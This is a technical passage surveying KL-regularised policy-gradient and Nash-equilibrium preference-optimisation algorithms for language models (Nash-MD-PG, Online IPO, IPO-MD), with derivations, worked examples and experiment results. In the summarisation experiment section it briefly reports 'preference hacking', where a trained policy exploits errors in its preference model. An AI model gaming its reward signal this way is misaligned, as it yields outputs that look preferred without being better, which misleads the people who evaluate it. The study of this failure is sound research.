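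Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, treat the direction of the divergence as one design choice among several. They point out that the average of k3 is exactly the unnormalised KL divergence, a version for quantities that need not sum to one, which adds Σ(π_ref − π_θ) to the usual formula. k3 is therefore a valid estimate of the divergence's value, but differentiating it as a loss still gives the wrong gradient for a penalty on KL(π_θ‖π_ref), because the added sum is zero for true probability distributions and leaves the correct gradient unchanged. They derive a separate loss for each divergence and criticise GRPO for omitting an importance weight when its samples come from an older policy.

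A better defence of k3 is that KL(π_ref‖π_θ) may be the more useful penalty. Zhang and Ba trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine and averaged its accuracy over seven datasets. With their hybrid estimate and a moving-average anchor in place of the fixed reference, penalising KL(anchor‖π_θ) gave 42.3% and penalising KL(π_θ‖anchor) gave 36.4%. The policy's entropy was higher for most of training with KL(anchor‖π_θ), so its responses stayed more varied. Penalising KL(π_θ‖anchor) gave 42.5% when they deliberately left in the gradient error that adds an extra push away from the most likely tokens.

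They also dispute the case for sequence-level gradients, arguing that in long chains of reasoning it is unhelpful to penalise an early token for every later departure from the reference. They cite WARP, an existing method with a sequence-level penalty, which averaged 10.6% on the same datasets against 31.2% for GRPO with token-level k3. WARP differs from GRPO in more than the penalty, so the gap can't be attributed to the penalty alone. The accuracy gains that Shah and colleagues report support sequence-level gradients, but their responses had at most 1,024 tokens, which may partly explain the different findings.

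The disagreement is partly about which objective a paper states. If the objective contains KL(π_θ‖π_ref), differentiating k3 does not optimise it, whatever the experimental results. If the stated penalty is KL(π_ref‖π_θ), the same code is correct for a single token and approximate for a sequence. The distinction also matters for training from preferences because the formula for π★ and the uniqueness of the equilibrium both depend on the divergence KL(π‖π_ref) between distributions over whole responses. Training with k3 at each token might produce a good model, but the formula and the uniqueness result do not describe that model.

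### What training software does

According to *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, Kimi k1.5 was trained with k2 in its surrogate update, while DeepSeekMath used k3. In June 2025, Tang and Munos named TRL and Open Instruct as libraries that differentiate a KL estimate, and they traced the practice to the pseudocode of GRPO and the papers that borrowed from it.

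The same software often offers the correct gradient as an option. Shah and colleagues list the settings that produce it in three libraries. VeRL and SkyRL require the k1 estimator and a switch that moves the penalty into the reward. OpenRLHF requires the k1 estimator with the KL-loss option left off. Another library, Prime-RL, appears to have removed its KL loss term. The estimator's name alone is therefore not enough to tell what a run optimises, because k1 is correct in the reward but useless in the loss.

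Whether the gradient is correct depends on the source of the samples as well as the placement of the penalty. Thinking Machines Lab's StableReinforce penalises the divergence from the policy that generated the responses to the policy in training, KL(π_sampler‖π_θ). It estimates this with k1 by default, or optionally k3, and inverts the probability ratio in each to match the direction of the divergence. Because the responses come from a distribution that does not depend on θ, the gradient has no sampling term that automatic differentiation would omit, so both estimates have the correct gradient.

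## Nash-MD-PG and Nash-EMA-PG: policy gradients against a chosen opponent

The regularised preference game doesn't say which policy should supply the response to be beaten during training. Munos and colleagues propose two algorithms that share one gradient formula and differ only in this choice. Nash-MD-PG plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. Nash-EMA-PG plays against a policy whose parameters are a moving average of past ones. (PG stands for policy gradient and MD for mirror descent, the optimisation method behind the first algorithm.)

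### The loss and its frozen parts

For each prompt, the current policy π_θ generates a response y, the opponent π' generates a response y', and a preference model returns P(y ≻ y'). Both algorithms multiply the score function ∇log π_θ(y) by the weight w(y) given earlier for the regularised game. With every frozen quantity marked, the loss to minimise is

L(θ) = −sg(P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))) · log π_θ(y), with y ∼ sg(π_θ) and y' ∼ sg(π')

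Of the frozen quantities, only the log-ratio needs an explicit detach in code.

Munos and colleagues write τ for the penalty weight, which is β here, and μ for the reference policy. Their β, which is α below, is the mixing weight that defines the opponent.

A human rater can compare the two responses in place of the preference model. The program then replaces P(y ≻ y') with 1 if the rater prefers y and 0 otherwise. The average gradient is then that of the raters' true preferences, with no error from a learned model, but the raters have to answer during training. For long responses, the paper suggests the cumulative form of the KL term.

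### The two opponents

The opponent in Nash-MD-PG is a geometric mixture, which averages log-probabilities instead of probabilities:

π'(y) ∝ π_θ(y)^(1−α) π_ref(y)^α

At α = 0 the opponent is the current policy, which is self-play. At α = 1 the opponent is the fixed reference, and the goal of training is to find the best response to it. In the two-response example, the policy gives response a probability 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.5, so a mixture with α = 0.5 gives it probability 2/3.

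*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which introduced IPO-MD, notes that keeping the opponent's responses close to the original data, as mixing does, may have some benefit. A learned preference model is likely to be more accurate on responses that resemble its training data.

The mixture depends on θ, but the update must treat it as fixed, as in self-play. If the derivative also passed through the mixture, the policy could raise its win rate by making the opponent worse. In the two-response example, differentiating through the mixture would reduce the gradient of the win probability from 0.032 to 0.0098 at α = 0.5 and to 0.0011 at α = 0.125.

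The opponent in Nash-EMA-PG is a policy whose parameters are an exponential moving average of θ with update rate κ. The idea comes from fictitious play, a classical method in which each player responds to the uniform mixture of the other's past strategies. Storing every past policy is impractical for language models, so the algorithm averages their parameters instead.

Averaging the parameters of past policies gives a different policy from mixing the policies themselves, because a network's output is not linear in its parameters. Even for a table of logits, averaging gives a geometric mixture, whereas fictitious play uses an arithmetic one. If two past policies gave a response probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5, the arithmetic mixture would give it 0.745 and the averaged logits would give it 0.909. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that parameter averaging isn't guaranteed to match the mixture,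 but cite earlier deep learning work as evidence that it is a reasonable first-order approximation.

### Sampling from a mixture

To sample from an arithmetic mixture of two language models, one can pick a model at random and generate the whole response with it. This does not work for a geometric mixture, whose normalising constant is a sum over every possible response. Munos and colleagues therefore mix the models one token at a time. At each position they average the two models' logits with weights 1 − α and α, apply the softmax and sample the next token.

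This requires running both models for every token of the opponent's response, but no additional copy of the weights, since the KL penalty already requires the reference model. Nash-EMA-PG runs only one model for the opponent but must store a third set of parameters.

The token-by-token opponent differs slightly from the mixture defined above. Suppose a and b are first tokens, with the probabilities of the two-response example. After b, the policy and the reference give the second token the same probabilities. After a, the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At α = 0.5, the probability of starting with a is 54.5% under the mixture over whole responses, which gives less weight to openings after which the two models' probabilities differ. It is 66.7% under the token-by-token version, which ignores later tokens. Munos and colleagues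 leave the effect of this difference to future work.

The loss uses the opponent's response y' but not its probability, so even with the approximation, the update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient against whichever opponent generated y'. However, the approximation changes the opponent, so any convergence guarantee that depends on playing the exact mixture no longer applies.

### The tabular algorithm and its theorem

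The guarantee belongs to Nash-MD, a tabular algorithm that stores a separate probability for each response and uses exact win probabilities. At step t, with learning rate η_t, it first moves the current policy towards the reference:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−η_tβ) π_ref(y)^(η_tβ)

It then looks for a policy that beats this mixture without moving far from it:

π_{t+1} = argmax over π of [η_t P(π ≻ π_mix) − KL(π‖π_mix)]

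The solution multiplies each probability by an exponential of its success against the mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp(η_t P(y ≻ π_mix))

With the schedule η_t = 2/(β(t + 2)), Munos and colleagues prove that

KL(π★‖π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1))

where π★ is the equilibrium of the regularised game. This is last-iterate convergence, so the algorithm can return its final policy and discard the earlier ones. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) contrasts this guarantee with that of SPO, another self-play method, for which the uniform mixture of all past policies approximates the equilibrium.

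The proof tracks the divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy through one step. Moving towards the reference multiplies that divergence by 1 − η_tβ and adds a correction that compares how far π★ and the mixture lie from the reference. The standard analysis of mirror descent shows that the second part of the step adds at most η_t(P(π_mix ≻ π_mix) − P(π★ ≻ π_mix)) + 2η_t². The first probability is 1/2 because a policy ties with itself. Adding the correction turns the rest into η_t(1/2 − P_β(π★ ≻ π_mix)), which is never positive because no policy has an advantage over the equilibrium. What remains is

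KL(π★‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η_tβ) KL(π★‖π_t) + 2η_t²

and induction over t gives the theorem. The terms combine in this way because the mixture is both the opponent and the policy from which the step starts.

The starting policy does not appear in the bound. At t = 0 the schedule sets η_tβ to 1, so the mixture is the reference policy and the first step produces the regularised best response to it. In the two-response example, that best response is the equilibrium, because the advantage of a over b is the same against every opponent.

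The theorem's bound is loose for small β. The equilibrium must at least tie with the reference in the regularised game, which already implies KL(π★‖π_ref) ≤ 1/(2β). At β = 0.008, the value used in the summarisation experiment below, this limit is 62.5. The theorem's bound falls below that only after about 2,000 exact steps and reaches 1 after about 125,000.

### Online mirror descent

Online mirror descent is the standard method from which Nash-MD departs. Applied to the same game, its update is

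π_{t+1} = argmax over π of [η_t P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π‖π_mix)]

The method keeps the KL term from Nash-MD and changes only the opponent, which is the current policy π_t instead of the mixture. The usual analysis bounds the method's average regret, its shortfall against the best fixed policy in hindsight, by a term that shrinks as 1/√T. The average of the policies therefore converges, but the current policy may keep circling the equilibrium.

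In the cycle of three raters, the choice of opponent can determine whether the policy converges. If the reference is uniform, so is the equilibrium. Near this equilibrium, one step of online mirror descent multiplies the size of a small deviation in the logits by √((1 − ηβ)² + η²/108), and one step of Nash-MD multiplies it by (1 − ηβ)√(1 + η²/108). With β = 0.05 and η = 10, these factors are 1.08 and 0.69, so online mirror descent spirals outwards while Nash-MD converges. With η = 1, they are 0.955 and 0.954, so the choice of opponent hardly matters.

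The theoretical contrast is also narrower than the terms "average" and "last-iterate" convergence suggest. Munos and colleagues point out that MTPO, which uses the online mirror descent update, provably converges in its last iterate in the regularised game. But its convergence rate depends on the inverse of the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy gives to any response. This probability is extremely small for text, so a rate that doesn't depend on it is a real improvement.

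### From the theorem to the loss

Nash-MD-PG replaces the table with a neural network and exact win probabilities with samples. It also takes only one gradient step on the maximisation that Nash-MD solves in full. A version closer to Nash-MD would freeze the mixture, take several gradient steps until the maximisation was solved, and then update the mixture.

The two algorithms appear to use different anchors, since Nash-MD penalises the divergence from the mixture and the loss penalises the divergence from the reference. For a single gradient step this makes no difference. Expanding the logarithm of the frozen mixture gives

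KL(π_θ‖sg(π_mix)) = (1 − α) KL(π_θ‖sg(π_θ)) + α KL(π_θ‖π_ref) + constant

The first term on the right has zero gradient at the current θ, because a divergence is smallest when its two arguments are equal. The total gradient is therefore α times the gradient of the reference penalty. If a second step used the same frozen mixture, θ would already have moved, and the first term would pull it back towards its earlier value.

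The mixing weight is a larger departure from the theorem. In Nash-MD it equals η_tβ = 2/(t + 2), which is 0.125 at step 14 and 0.0002 at step 10,000, so the opponent approaches the current policy. Nash-MD-PG keeps α constant and tunes it separately from β. If training settles, it settles where

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π')/β)

and π' is still a mixture. The equilibrium has the same formula with π in place of π'. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe the equilibrium formula as the target of Nash-MD and several of its successors, but a constant α above zero shifts the target.

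The shift can be small. In the three-rater cycle, let the reference give y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and let β be 0.1. The policies that satisfy the formula are then:

| Mixing weight α | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the equilibrium) | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 1 (best response to the reference) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Self-play thus has the right fixed point, but Munos and colleagues do not expect its last iterate to converge. They suggest decaying the mixing weight in future work to bring the practical algorithm closer to the theory.

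Hugging Face's *Nash-MD Trainer*, part of the TRL library, has separate settings for the penalty weight and the mixing weight, and either can be given as a list of values to change it during training. The preference can come from a pairwise judge or a reward model, although a reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences. The trainer logs the average probability that the policy's response beats the mixture's. With a mixing weight of zero, this figure stays at 1/2 on average, however much the policy improves.

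### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the algorithms on summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on 92,820 human comparisons and used it to train smaller policies for 10,000 steps each. Every policy started from the same supervised fine-tuned model, which also served as the reference. They tried four penalty weights and chose β = 0.008, and they tried nine mixing weights from 0 to 1.

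The evaluation used a different and much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge, with 2,000 samples for each pair of policies. This gives a 95% confidence interval of at most ±2.3 percentage points. The table shows how often each policy beat the supervised model, a conventional RLHF baseline and the self-play policy.

| Mixing weight α | Against supervised model | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
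|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (reference) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

Munos and colleagues conclude that weights from 0.125 to 0.375 work best and that a mixed opponent is better than either extreme. The evidence is strong at the upper end, where results fall steeply as α approaches 1, but weaker near zero. The policy with α = 0.125 clearly beat self-play, and no other policy in the comparison won more than 47% of its contests against it. But α = 0.25 only tied with self-play, although it lies between two values that did better. The table has one policy for each weight, and its confidence intervals reflect the sampling of comparisons but not the variation between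 training runs. The dip at 0.25 suggests this variation is large enough to make the ranking of small weights uncertain.

The policy with α = 1 was trained only to beat the supervised model, yet it beat that model less often than any other policy in the table. The paper suggests "preference hacking" as the explanation, in which a policy exploits errors the preference model makes against one particular opponent. A larger judge that doesn't share those errors would then give the policy a lower score.

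For Nash-EMA-PG, the paper reports results with averaging weights of 0.999 and 0.9995 (κ = 0.001 and κ = 0.0005). The final policies won 46.8% and 32.0% of the time against the RLHF baseline, less often than Nash-MD-PG with α up to 0.5. The policies with averaged parameters won more often, 47.7% and 51.0% of the time. At κ = 0.0005, the averaged policy also beat the final one 65.9% of the time, which fits the idea behind fictitious play that the average is what converges. Munos and colleagues suspect that averaging parameters approximates a real mixture of policies poorly here.

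These results also suggest that the opponent's parameters are a recursive average, as the paper describes them, even though the printed formula combines the current parameters with the initial ones rather than with the previous average. Under the printed formula, with a weight of 0.999 on the initial parameters, the opponent would have stayed almost identical to the supervised model for the whole run. The trained policy should then have scored close to the α = 1 policy's 14.8% against the baseline, but it scored 46.8%.

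Munos and colleagues warn against reading the RLHF column as a direct comparison of two approaches. The baseline learned from a reward model and the other policies from a preference model, so differences in the quality of those two models affect the result. The baseline also had its own penalty weight, 0.05. The result depends on the judge too. Self-play beat the baseline 74.1% of the time under the regularised preference used in training, but 48.9% of the time with PaLM 2 as the judge. Their stated aim was to show that the method works in a practical language-model setting, and they did not try to optimise its settings fully.

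## Online IPO and IPO-MD: a squared loss whose gradient is a policy gradient

Nash-MD-PG samples two responses for each update but changes the probability of only one. When the opponent is the current policy, both responses come from the same distribution, so an update can use both, as Online IPO does. Its loss is a squared error, but its expected gradient is the self-play policy gradient.

### From a fixed dataset to the policy's own samples

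Azar and colleagues introduced the original loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), in 2023 for a fixed dataset of compared responses. Let ℓ(y) = log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) be the log-ratio of a whole response, and let h = ℓ(y) − ℓ(y'). Let p be 1 if y wins the comparison and 0 if it loses. The loss on one pair is

(h − (p − 1/2)/β)²

The target for h is 1/(2β) when y wins and −1/(2β) when it loses, so the loss for each comparison is smallest when the winner's log-ratio exceeds the loser's by exactly 1/(2β). The loss penalises overshooting this gap as much as undershooting it by the same amount. This keeps the policy near the reference even if the same response wins every comparison in the data.

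No policy can match the target on every pair, so training finds a least-squares fit. Suppose both responses come from a fixed distribution μ. The average target for a pair is then (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/β, and the difference of log-ratios ℓ(y) − ℓ(y') fits it best when ℓ(y) equals P(y ≻ μ)/β plus a constant. The resulting policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/β), which is the regularised best response to μ.

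In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Daniele Calandriello and colleagues replace the dataset with samples from the current policy:

L(θ) = E[(h − (p − 1/2)/β)²], with y, y' ∼ sg(π_θ)

Training can now stop only at a policy that is its own best response, which is the equilibrium π★ of the regularised game. Each update also changes the distribution over which the loss is averaged, so π★ is more precisely a fixed point, although Calandriello and colleagues call it the minimiser of this loss.

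### The gradient, step by step

Let s(y) = ∇log π_θ(y) be the score function. With the sampling distribution frozen, only h depends on θ, and its derivative is s(y) − s(y'). The chain rule gives

∇L = 2 E[h (s(y) − s(y'))] − (2/β) E[(p − 1/2)(s(y) − s(y'))]

Expanding h (s(y) − s(y')) gives four products. The products ℓ(y)s(y) and ℓ(y')s(y') each average to ∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref). The cross products ℓ(y)s(y') and ℓ(y')s(y) average to zero because the two responses are independent and the score function has mean zero. The first expectation is therefore 2∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

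In the second expectation, p averages to P(y ≻ y') for a given pair. Exchanging the names of y and y' changes the sign of P(y ≻ y') − 1/2, so the term with −s(y') has the same average as the term with s(y). Together they give 2 E[(P(y ≻ y') − 1/2) s(y)], which is twice the gradient of the win probability against a frozen copy of the policy. Hence

∇L = −(4/β) ∇[P(π_θ ≻ sg(π_θ)) − β KL(π_θ‖π_ref)]

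Gradient descent on the loss is gradient ascent on the self-play payoff. Calandriello and colleagues give the factor as 2/β because their proof includes only the cases in which the first response wins. The cases in which it loses contribute an equal amount.

The two-response example confirms the result. At β = 0.1 the payoff has gradient 0.032 − 0.1 × 0.2218 = 0.0098, so the loss should have gradient −0.0098 × 40 = −0.393 (using unrounded values). We can also compute this gradient directly. The policy generates two different responses with probability 0.32. In either order, the log-ratio of a exceeds that of b by 1.386 and the average target is 2, so the derivative is 2 × (1.386 − 2) = −1.227. Pairs of identical responses contribute nothing, so the gradient of the loss is 0.32 × −1.227 = −0.393.

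The factor 4/β makes the raw gradient larger when the penalty is weaker. In their code, Calandriello and colleagues multiply the loss by β and drop the constants, which leaves βh² minus the difference between the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser. The gradient is then four times that of the payoff at any β. This scaling matters for plain gradient descent, but much less for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient.

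### One pair as a policy-gradient sample

Tiapkin and colleagues point out that the match holds for individual samples as well as on average. The gradient from one pair is

−(2/β) (p − 1/2 − βh) (s(y) − s(y'))

This is a REINFORCE estimate that raises the log-probability of one response and lowers that of the other with the same weight. They interpret it as using a leave-one-out baseline for a group of two, in which each response is the other's baseline. This holds exactly for the KL part, where the baseline for βℓ(y) is βℓ(y').

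The win term is half what the usual leave-one-out estimator would give. If y scores p and y' scores 1 − p, the leave-one-out difference is 2p − 1, which is twice the p − 1/2 in the formula. The baseline 1 − p comes from the same comparison as p, so it depends on y and doubles the average gradient of the win probability. Using wins and losses as rewards in a generic leave-one-out routine therefore has the effect of halving the intended β.

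A similar factor affects the Online IPO loss as Tiapkin and colleagues print it. Their target is p/(2β), where p is 0 or 1, but it would be correct if outcomes were coded as +1 and −1. With 0 and 1, the preference part of the gradient is half as large as it should be. This doubles the relative weight of the KL penalty, and the example would end at π(a) = 0.73 instead of 0.88. Their gradient estimator and the loss they use for Nash Prox both correctly subtract 1/2, which suggests a slip of notation in this one formula.

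Using both responses never increases the variance, because it averages two estimates of the same gradient, one from y and one from y', that have equal variances. Calandriello and colleagues prove this only under an extra condition on the policy and the preferences, but under that condition the variance falls by at least half. The condition fails in the two-response example because the two scores have opposite signs. The variance still falls by 35%, which lowers the standard deviation of a single-pair estimate of the payoff gradient from 0.0177 to 0.0143.

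Those figures assume that a preference model supplies the probability P(y ≻ y'). If a judge returns only a win or a loss, the standard deviation of the two-sided estimate rises to 0.130, about thirteen times the gradient. Calandriello and colleagues use the probability, weighting the loss for "y wins" by P(y ≻ y') and the loss for "y' wins" by P(y' ≻ y). The weighted sum has the same derivative as the loss obtained by substituting P(y ≻ y') for p.

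### What freezing the samples prevents

If the derivative also passed through the sampling distribution, the policy could reduce the loss by changing which pairs it generates. With exact win probabilities as targets, the loss in the two-response example is

2 π(a) π(b) (θ − 2)²

because identical pairs cost nothing. Freezing the samples leaves only (θ − 2)² to differentiate, so training moves to θ = 2, where π(a) = 0.88, from any starting point. Without the freeze, the policy could also shrink the factor π(a)π(b), which approaches zero as the policy comes to give the same answer every time. A policy that began with π(a) below about 0.20 would then end up always answering b, although raters prefer a.

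The logged loss is a poor measure of progress for a related reason. With single verdicts as targets, the expected loss in the example is 23.84 at the current policy and 24.16 at the equilibrium, so it rises as training succeeds. This happens because the policy samples identical pairs more often as it becomes more deterministic, and their verdicts are random, so no policy can predict them.

The squared error also affects where training stops. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used loss for fixed datasets, uses −log σ(βh) with h measured from loser to winner. Sampling its pairs from the current policy gives Online DPO, which stops in the example when σ(βh) equals 0.7, requiring h = 8.47 and π(a) = 0.9998. Calandriello and colleagues show that when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the usual RLHF solution is a stationary point of Online DPO. With only two responses, the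 equilibrium of the preference game is a stationary point of Online DPO only if each response is preferred half the time. Online DPO and Online IPO can still agree in special cases, such as rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference, where symmetry makes the uniform policy stationary for both.

### IPO-MD

IPO-MD keeps the squared loss and draws both responses from a frozen copy of π_mix, the geometric mixture of policy and reference that Nash-MD-PG uses as its opponent. With mixing weight α = 0 the method is Online IPO. For any α, training can stop only where

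π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_mix)/β)

as in Nash-MD-PG, so a constant α above zero shifts the result away from the equilibrium here too.

Calandriello and colleagues also identify which game the shifted solution solves. Raising both sides of the condition to the power 1 − α and multiplying by π_ref(y)^α turns the left side into the mixture and the right side into π_ref(y) exp((1 − α)P(y ≻ π_mix)/β). The mixture is thus the exact equilibrium of a game with penalty weight β/(1 − α). Training with penalty β(1 − α) and then generating from the mixture would therefore give the equilibrium for β, but generation would require running the reference model alongside the trained one. This result is exact only for the mixture over whole responses, not for the token-by-token version that both algorithms use in practice.

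The two algorithms reach the same solution by different gradients. Nash-MD-PG averages over responses from π_θ, and IPO-MD over responses from the mixture:

∇L = −(4/β) E[(P(y ≻ π_mix) − 1/2 − β(ℓ(y) − ℓ̄)) ∇log π_θ(y)], with y ∼ π_mix

Here ℓ̄ is the average log-ratio under the mixture. Calandriello and colleagues omit it because they assume in their proof that the score function of π_θ averages to zero under the mixture. It does so only under π_θ, and in the two-response example with α = 0.5, its average under the mixture is −0.133. Without ℓ̄, the formula would generally be non-zero at the solution above, which they derive correctly with a separate argument. The error affects the stated gradient but not the algorithm, because automatic differentiation of the squared loss includes the centring.

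In the example, the mixture also speeds up learning. At α = 0.5 it gives response *a* probability 2/3, so the two responses differ in 44% of pairs instead of 32%, and the gradient grows in magnitude from −0.393 to −0.546.

### Sampling and opposition as separate choices

In the IPO losses above, one distribution supplies both the responses that the update changes and the responses they have to beat. Horwitz and colleagues separate the two roles. They draw y and y' from a sampling distribution ρ and measure each against an opponent μ:

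E[(h − (P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ))/β)²], with y, y' ∼ ρ

When the policy has one logit per response, collected in a vector θ, the gradient is

2 Σ(ρ) (θ − θ_ref − Pμ/β)

The vector Pμ lists each response's probability of beating μ. The expression in brackets compares the current logits with those of the best response to μ, and training stops when this expression has the same value for every response. The matrix Σ(ρ) is the average of (1_y − 1_y')(1_y − 1_y')ᵀ, where 1_y has a one in the position of y and zeros elsewhere. It determines how fast each log-ratio changes. If ρ covers every response, Σ(ρ) has no effect on where training stops for a given μ.

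When ρ = μ, this is the gradient of the IPO loss with pairwise targets. When ρ = π_θ, it is −4/β times the policy gradient against μ, so the formula also covers Nash-MD-PG, although the Nash-MD-PG loss has no squared error.

| Algorithm | Sampling distribution ρ | Opponent μ | Training stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO on a fixed dataset | Dataset | Dataset | Best response to the dataset |
| Online IPO | Current policy | Current policy | Equilibrium |
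| IPO-MD | Mixture | Mixture | Best response to its own mixture |
| Nash-MD-PG | Current policy | Mixture | Best response to its own mixture |

Horwitz and colleagues place two later algorithms, MPO and EGPO, in the same framework. EGPO is an extragradient method, which takes a provisional step and uses the gradient at that point for the actual update. It needs pairs sampled uniformly from all possible responses. This has a mathematical advantage, because Σ(ρ) then corrects every log-ratio at the same rate, whereas sampling from the policy rarely corrects responses the policy rarely gives. But as Tiapkin and colleagues object, a uniform sample of all possible texts is useless in practice.

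The framework's main purpose is to change how success against μ is measured. The entries of Pμ are averages, so they don't show how a response's success varies. Suppose one response beats each of the opponent's responses with probability 0.5, while another wins with probability 0.9 against half of them and 0.1 against the rest. Both average 0.5. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a risk measure, such as the average over the worst cases. Over the worst half, the two responses score 0.5 and 0.1, and at β = 0.1 the best-response policy multiplies the odds in favour of the first by e⁴, or about 55.

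A risk measure of this kind is not linear, so the two players' payoffs may no longer add up to a constant, which would ordinarily require training a separate model for each player. Horwitz and colleagues prove that one model is still enough if adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the measured risk. The game then has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, given by the usual formula with the risk-adjusted values in place of Pμ. Applying a risk measure to the prompts or to the sampling distribution ρ instead affects training but doesn't change the solution for each prompt. Horwitz and colleagues report improved safety scores with no statistically significant loss in win rate.

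### A convergence theorem for self-play

The fixed-point results say where Online IPO can stop but not whether it gets there. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that it does, under conditions, for an algorithm they call self-play policy gradient (SPG). It updates

θ_{t+1} = T(θ_t − γ_t g_t)

where γ_t is the step size and g_t is the average of the two-response estimate over a batch of B_t pairs. The program clips each weight to the range from −M to M. The operator T is an optional correction after each step, for instance to keep the parameters in a region where the other assumptions hold, and it must not increase the policy's suboptimality. Because the sampled gradients match those of Online IPO up to scale and clipping, the theorem covers both methods.

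The other assumptions concern how parameters affect the policy and the cost J(θ; μ) = P(μ ≻ π_θ) + β KL(π_θ‖π_ref) of playing against a fixed opponent μ:

- A change in θ changes the response probabilities by at most G times as much, measured by the sum of absolute differences.
- The gradient of J changes at a rate of at most L.
- The squared gradient is at least 2m times the suboptimality, up to an error ε_PL. This is an approximate Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, and it rules out flat regions far from the solution.
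- The gradient estimate has small bias, and its noise shrinks as the batch grows.

The third assumption replaces convexity, which fails for neural networks and even for a table of logits. If the condition βm ≥ G² also holds, exact gradients with step size γ = 1/(2L) give

SubOpt_β(π_t) ≤ (1 − γm/2)^t SubOpt_β(π_0) + O(ε_PL/m)

The current policy therefore converges at a geometric rate, apart from a floor that reflects what the chosen class of policies cannot represent.

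The condition arises because the opponent is a copy of the policy and changes with it. The suboptimality compares the policy's cost against this copy with the cost of the best response to the copy. After a step, both the copy and its best response have changed, so some of the progress against the old opponent may be lost against the new one. The proof bounds this lost progress by half the product of the change in the policy and the distance from the new policy to its best response. The change is at most Gγ‖g‖, where g is the gradient. The distance is at most √(2 SubOpt/β) by Pinsker's inequality, which bounds differences in probability by the KL divergence.

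For small steps, the progress against the old opponent is about γ‖g‖². The two bounds and the third assumption together imply that the change in the opponent cancels at most a fraction G/(2√(βm)) of that progress. When βm ≥ G², this fraction is at most one half, so at least half of the progress remains to offset the error from the finite step size.

Noisy gradients make the drift worse. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, noise adds a term proportional to γ² to the bound, which becomes negligible at small step sizes because the progress is proportional to γ. In this proof, the product of the noise and the distance to the best response leaves a term proportional to γ, so smaller steps do not reduce it relative to the progress. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore increase the batch size in proportion to t while the step size falls as 1/t. With high probability, the suboptimality then falls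 as 1/t, down to a floor set by ε_PL and the gradient bias.

To reach suboptimality ε (plus the ε_PL error), the method needs the following, ignoring logarithmic factors:

| Setting | Updates | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one logit per response | 1/ε | 1/ε² |
| Many prompts, general policies that meet the assumptions | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |

The number of comparisons is the square of the number of updates because the batches grow. The rates in the second row are worse because the reference policy may give some responses very little probability on some prompts. This can make the log-ratios very large, so the clipping range M has to widen as 1/√ε to keep the bias small. If such prompts are rare enough, the rates in the first row apply.

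We can infer little from these rates about how much training a language model needs. In the one-prompt setting, the smallest β that the theorem allows depends on the lowest probability that the reference policy assigns to any response. For text, this probability is at most one divided by the number of possible texts.

### Whether the condition on β is necessary

Tiapkin and colleagues give mixed accounts of whether the condition βm ≥ G² is necessary. Alongside the theorem, they say it is unclear whether the condition is an artefact of the analysis, and they note that a similar algorithm doesn't need it when updating probabilities directly. They also report that in rock-paper-scissors experiments, suboptimality may not decrease steadily when β is small, which they say makes last-iterate convergence impossible. Later, they describe the uneven progress of Online IPO and other methods on a larger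 synthetic problem as "a direct demonstration of a necessity" of the condition.

Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to check by hand. Let each of three responses beat one rival with certainty and lose to the other, let the reference be uniform, and give the policy one logit per response. The equilibrium is uniform. Near it, one exact gradient step of size γ multiplies a small deviation in the logits by

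√((1 − γβ/3)² + γ²/108)

The penalty pulls the policy straight towards the equilibrium, while the preferences push it sideways around it. With γ = 1 and β = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 0.971, so the policy spirals inwards. At β = 0.01 the factor is 1.0013, and the policy slowly spirals outwards. Halving the step size to γ = 0.5 lowers the factor to 0.9995, so the policy converges again. For small β, it converges if γ is below about 72β.

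The theorem's condition is far stricter. In this game m is at most β/3 and G is at least 0.7, so βm ≥ G² requires β to be at least 1.2. With a penalty that strong, even the best response to an opponent who always plays rock plays paper only 48% of the time.

βm ≥ G² is therefore not necessary for convergence near the equilibrium in this game. The same is true of any preference function when the policy has one logit per response and the reference gives every response some probability. The preference part of the linearised update only rotates deviations, and the penalty shrinks them, so a small enough step always works. Some lower limit on β is nonetheless real for a fixed step size. The theorem's step of 1/(2L) does not shrink as β falls, because L does not grow, so at a small enough β it exceeds the stable limit. Uneven progress at small β, as in the experiments, is consistent with a step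 that is too large and does not show that the method cannot converge.

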